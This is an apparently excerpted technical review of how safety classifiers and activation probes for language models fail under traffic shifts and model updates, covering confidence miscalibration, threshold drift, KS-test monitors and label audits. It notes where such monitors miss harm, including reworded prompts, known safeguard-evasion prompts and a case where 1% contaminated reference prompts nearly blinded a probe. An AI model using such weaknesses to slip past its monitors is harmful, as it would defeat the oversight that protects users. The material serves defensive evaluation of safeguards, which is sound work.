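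Several of the earlier assumptions can fail at once for safety classifiers. The share of harmful prompts may jump during an attack, and the new prompts may not resemble the old ones. Developers also sometimes replace the language model, which changes the input to every probe. If they change their policy on what counts as harmful, the same text can need a different label.

### Confidence after a model update

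In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested how changing a probe's inputs affects its confidence. They took 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and used two small Qwen models to turn each comment into an embedding, a list of about a thousand numbers. They trained a logistic regression on these embeddings as the probe. They then perturbed the embeddings of the test comments to imitate a model update, without changing the probe.

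Before the perturbation, the probe had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 and a mean confidence of 85%. A perturbation of size 0.028 lowered the AUC to 0.50 and accuracy to 52%, no better than guessing, but mean confidence fell only to 73%. At the largest perturbation, ECE rose from 0.012 to 0.226. The researchers warn that monitoring average confidence would not reliably reveal such a failure, because it can stay at 70% to 75% while balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on toxic and harmless text) is 50% to 55%.

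Confidence can stay high because it depends only on how far a comment's score is from zero. A score of +2 means an 88% chance that the comment is toxic, and a score of −2 means an 88% chance that it is harmless. Random noise can move a comment's score from one to the other, making the answer wrong but no less confident.

The study did not test any real update, and its perturbations may be larger than they sound. The paper equates a size of 0.02 with a rotation of about one degree. But its formula for random noise applies noise of that size to each of 896 dimensions. The combined noise is about 60% of the embedding's length, which corresponds to a rotation of about 31 degrees.

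*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measures how well probes work after the model itself changes. Storing a model's weights at lower precision, a common way to save money, lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of cases. Fine-tuning lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left about one in seven probes with an AUC below 0.70.

Most of this damage was reversible without labels. Duan ran the old and new models on the same prompts and fitted a map from the new hidden states to the old ones. In a smaller set of tests, this repaired all 111 damaged probes. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost AUC or if its AUC rose above 0.70.

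AUC measures only ranking, though, and a probe can rank prompts as well as before while its scores change meaning. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with a related public version. AUC never changed by more than 0.006 in 18 tests, but the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in another.

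In the worst case, this false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probe also caught 79% of harmful prompts instead of 40%. If 1% of prompts are harmful, the chance that a flagged prompt is harmful would still fall from 28% to 5%.

A repair like Duan's did not solve this problem. When Shire and Kim fitted the map by ridge regression, the false-positive rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. Resetting the threshold worked much better. They ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and chose the threshold that flagged 1% of them. This brought the average false-positive rate to within 4% of its target in each of the nine tests they report.

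This method needs no new labels because the prompts have not changed, so the old labels still apply. It does not show how many harmful prompts the probe catches, and it depends on the stored prompts being trustworthy. When 1% of them were contaminated, the reset probe caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

### What unlabelled data can refute

When the traffic itself changes, old labels are less useful, but you can still test some assumptions. Under label shift, the target histogram must be a mixture of the source classes' histograms. *Quantification under prior probability shift* (2018) gives a statistical test that rejects label shift if no mixture fits.

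Suppose a classifier scores harmful texts "high" 70% of the time, "medium" 20% and "low" 10%, and harmless texts "high" 10% of the time, "medium" 20% and "low" 70%. Then 20% of scores should be "medium" whatever the mix of harmful and harmless texts. If 35% of 1,000 new texts score "medium", chance cannot plausibly explain the difference, so the scores within at least one class must have changed.

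A good fit can occur without label shift. World A, where positives became rarer, and World B, where they became harder to recognise, both had 32% "high" scores, but label shift holds only in World A. With two possible outputs, the test could rarely reject label shift, because any share of "high" scores between 20% and 80% fits some mixture. Finer bins can reveal more violations, but the scores within a class can always change in a way that leaves the overall distribution consistent with a mixture.

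Lipton and colleagues' test for changed class proportions cannot settle this, because it assumes label shift. In World B, it would report a change in proportions that never happened. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) relies on the same assumption to infer a change in class proportions from a change in the inputs.

The covariate shift assumption is even harder to refute. It allows any change in the mix of inputs, so unlabelled inputs alone can never contradict it. For example, a change of policy on what counts as harmful can break the assumption even if the texts are exactly the same as before.

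### Watching the scores for a change

A more modest aim is to detect that something has changed. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test can help by comparing two samples of scores. At each cut-off, it finds the share of each sample that falls below, and its statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. In the two-output example, a fall in "high" scores from 50% to 32% gives a statistic of 0.18.

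*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) used this test to monitor four safety classifiers. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five shifted collections, such as reworded harmful prompts or prompts in mixed languages. Leong set the alarm threshold using 50 streams without a shift.

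The monitor detected the shift in 694 of 800 tests (86.8%). It also raised an alarm in the other 106, but those didn't count as detections because the alarm either came before the shift or also occurred in a matching stream without one. False-alarm rates on streams without a shift ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier. With the shorter window, the alarm came after an average of 40 shifted prompts.

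These shifts were abrupt, from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation where only part of the traffic changed, about 20% of it had to change before the KS monitor raised an alarm in at least 80% of streams. A method that accumulates small deviations over time could detect a 4% change, but took about 930 prompts to do so. Adding ordinary harmless traffic, such as code and creative writing, made false alarms 5.4 times as common unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on similar traffic.

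An alarm also doesn't mean that the classifier is making more mistakes. One of Leong's collections contained long harmless texts with harmful passages hidden in them, but the program cut the texts short, leaving only harmless material in two-thirds of them. The monitor still raised an alarm on them. Shire and Kim had a similar problem with model updates. A KS test raised an alarm for almost half of the updates that had not seriously changed the false-positive rate.

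They got better results by estimating that rate directly from the average and spread of the scores on stored harmless prompts. Suppose these scores are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33. Then 1% of them exceed it. If an update changes the average to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, about 6.4% do. Flagging any update that at least doubled or halved the estimated rate caught 92% of the damaging cases and cleared 90% of the others.

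### Adapting after an alarm

Leong also tried to adapt the classifiers after an alarm, using prediction sets meant to contain the correct label ("harmful" or "harmless") 90% of the time. Leong weighted the old labelled cases with a discriminator, as Pampari and Ermon did for images.

Reweighting failed for three of the four classifiers. For Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, coverage fell from 89% to 17.5% on reworded prompts, and reweighting raised it only to 19%. The discriminator separated the old texts from the new ones perfectly, so every old case received the same minimum weight, which is equivalent to no reweighting.

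Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers made the two collections overlap more. On a collection of known attempts to get around safeguards, this raised Llama Guard's coverage from 55.5% to 88.5%. But the labelled cases were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so no theorem guarantees that the improvement would carry over. Leong also did not measure how often the sets contained both labels. Such a set always includes the correct label, but the user can't learn from it which label is correct.

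*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) collects labels after an alarm. The method adds two probes to an existing safety classifier. One estimates the probability that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. The system reverses any verdict that is more likely wrong than right.

"Safe" and "unsafe" verdicts need separate estimates because their accuracy can differ at the same score. Suppose that at a given score, 90% of "safe" verdicts and 60% of "unsafe" ones are right, and 80% of the verdicts are "safe". A single calibration would give all of them 84%, which is 6 points too low for the "safe" verdicts and 24 points too high for the "unsafe" ones.

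The researchers trained the probes on labels from a language model that applied a written policy. These labels agreed with human labels about 92% of the time. On data of the same kind, the probes' estimates had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.011 to 0.014. After deployment, the system tracks these estimates without labels and raises an alarm if signs of error stay more frequent than usual.

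To test detection, they gradually added texts from a category of harm absent from the probes' training data, until these made up 30% of the traffic. They ran this test with Llama Guard 3, ten times for each of ten categories. The table compares their monitor with a KS test on the classifier's scores.

| Monitor | Shifts detected | False alarms on clean traffic | Share of new texts at first alarm (median) |
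|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated errors | 100 of 100 | 14 of 90 | 11.5% |
| KS test on scores | 100 of 100 | 0 of 90 | 13.4% |

The KS test was slightly slower but had no false alarms, so the error estimates offered little advantage for detection. They are useful mainly because they can be repaired. After an alarm, people or a language model label 300 texts to refit the probes and another 300 to check the result. The system accepts the new probes if, compared with before the shift, the share of harmful texts they catch falls by at most 5 percentage points and the share of harmless texts they block rises by at most 5. Otherwise it requests 300 more labels, up to a total of 1,500.

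In a separate run of 100 simulated shifts, this procedure succeeded 79 times, 64 of them in the first round. The median number of labels used was 600. Using every label in the dataset raised successes to 87. For the rest, Sandoval and Topcu propose fine-tuning the classifier itself, which they tried in one case.

The success rate may overstate how well the repairs worked. The new probes caught more harmful texts than the old ones in only 44 of the 79 successes, and the median gain was 1.4 points. The check on 300 texts had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, so it could not measure such small gains reliably. Some of the shifts had probably done little damage.

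### How many labels an audit needs

An alarm signals when to collect labels, but not how many are needed to support a guarantee. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* answers that question for prediction sets that must include the right label for at least 90% of cases in every class.

Unlabelled data cannot keep such prediction sets small without an assumption about the shift. If new slang could be either harmless or a new way of making harmful requests, the prediction sets for messages that use it must include "harmful" until someone labels some examples.

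The paper's audit uses labelled target cases from each class and scores how far the classifier's output is from each correct label. It then sets a cut-off for each class, and a prediction set includes every class whose score is below its cut-off. With few labels, the only safe cut-off is the highest score in the sample.

That cut-off is too low only if every sampled score falls within the lowest 90% of the class's scores. With 42 sampled scores, the probability of this is 0.9⁴², or about 1.2%. For an overall confidence of 95% with two classes, the chance of error must be at most 1.25% per class, so the audit needs at least 42 harmful and 42 harmless texts, or 84 labels in total. With 60 classes, it needs 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total.

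However, nobody knows which texts are harmful before labelling them. If 1% of the traffic is harmful, a random sample would need 4,200 texts to contain 42 harmful ones on average. By the paper's bound, a sample of 8,400 contains enough harmful texts with high probability.

These are minimums for getting any useful cut-off, and the resulting sets can be larger than necessary. In a test with 60 types of human movement, an audit with 79 labels per class produced sets 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary calibration on the same labels. With 149 labels per class, they were 2.25 times as large. Ordinary calibration, however, does not give the audit's joint guarantee.

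To keep coverage between 90% and 90% + η in all K classes, the number of labels per class must grow in proportion to

log(K) / η².

Halving η therefore takes four times as many labels. The paper proves that this many are enough and that, in the worst case, no audit with a fixed number of labels per class can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

Checking only average accuracy takes far fewer labels. With 100 random labels, measured accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points, which is small enough to notice that a classifier with 73% confidence is right only 52% of the time. Detecting a gap of 2 points would take about 2,500 labels. But an average can hide a failure in one class. In the paper's test of an image classifier moved from clip art to photographs, average coverage was 98%, but coverage of the worst of the 65 classes was 19%.

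### When to rely on labels

The main advantage of label-free methods is that they can check all the traffic and react within minutes. They can also repair a classifier when developers have an independent reason to trust the methods' assumption. For example, developers can use them to reset a threshold after a model update, because they know that the stored prompts and their labels have not changed.

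Such knowledge is rare for changes in traffic, which is a reason to audit regularly. Sahoo and colleagues recommend testing on labelled data and retraining at every model update. Duan would retest probes after any fine-tuning, but try a label-free repair before retraining them.

A system that collects labels only after an alarm has none for checking shifts that don't trigger one. When Sandoval and Topcu introduced several new categories of harm one after another, two never triggered an alarm, so the system collected no labels for them and the researchers could not confirm that these shifts were harmless. Labeling a small random sample on a fixed schedule would provide some evidence in such cases, although the sample would contain few harmful texts if they are rare. Using a language model makes frequent labeling affordable, but the model may misjudge the same texts that the classifier does.
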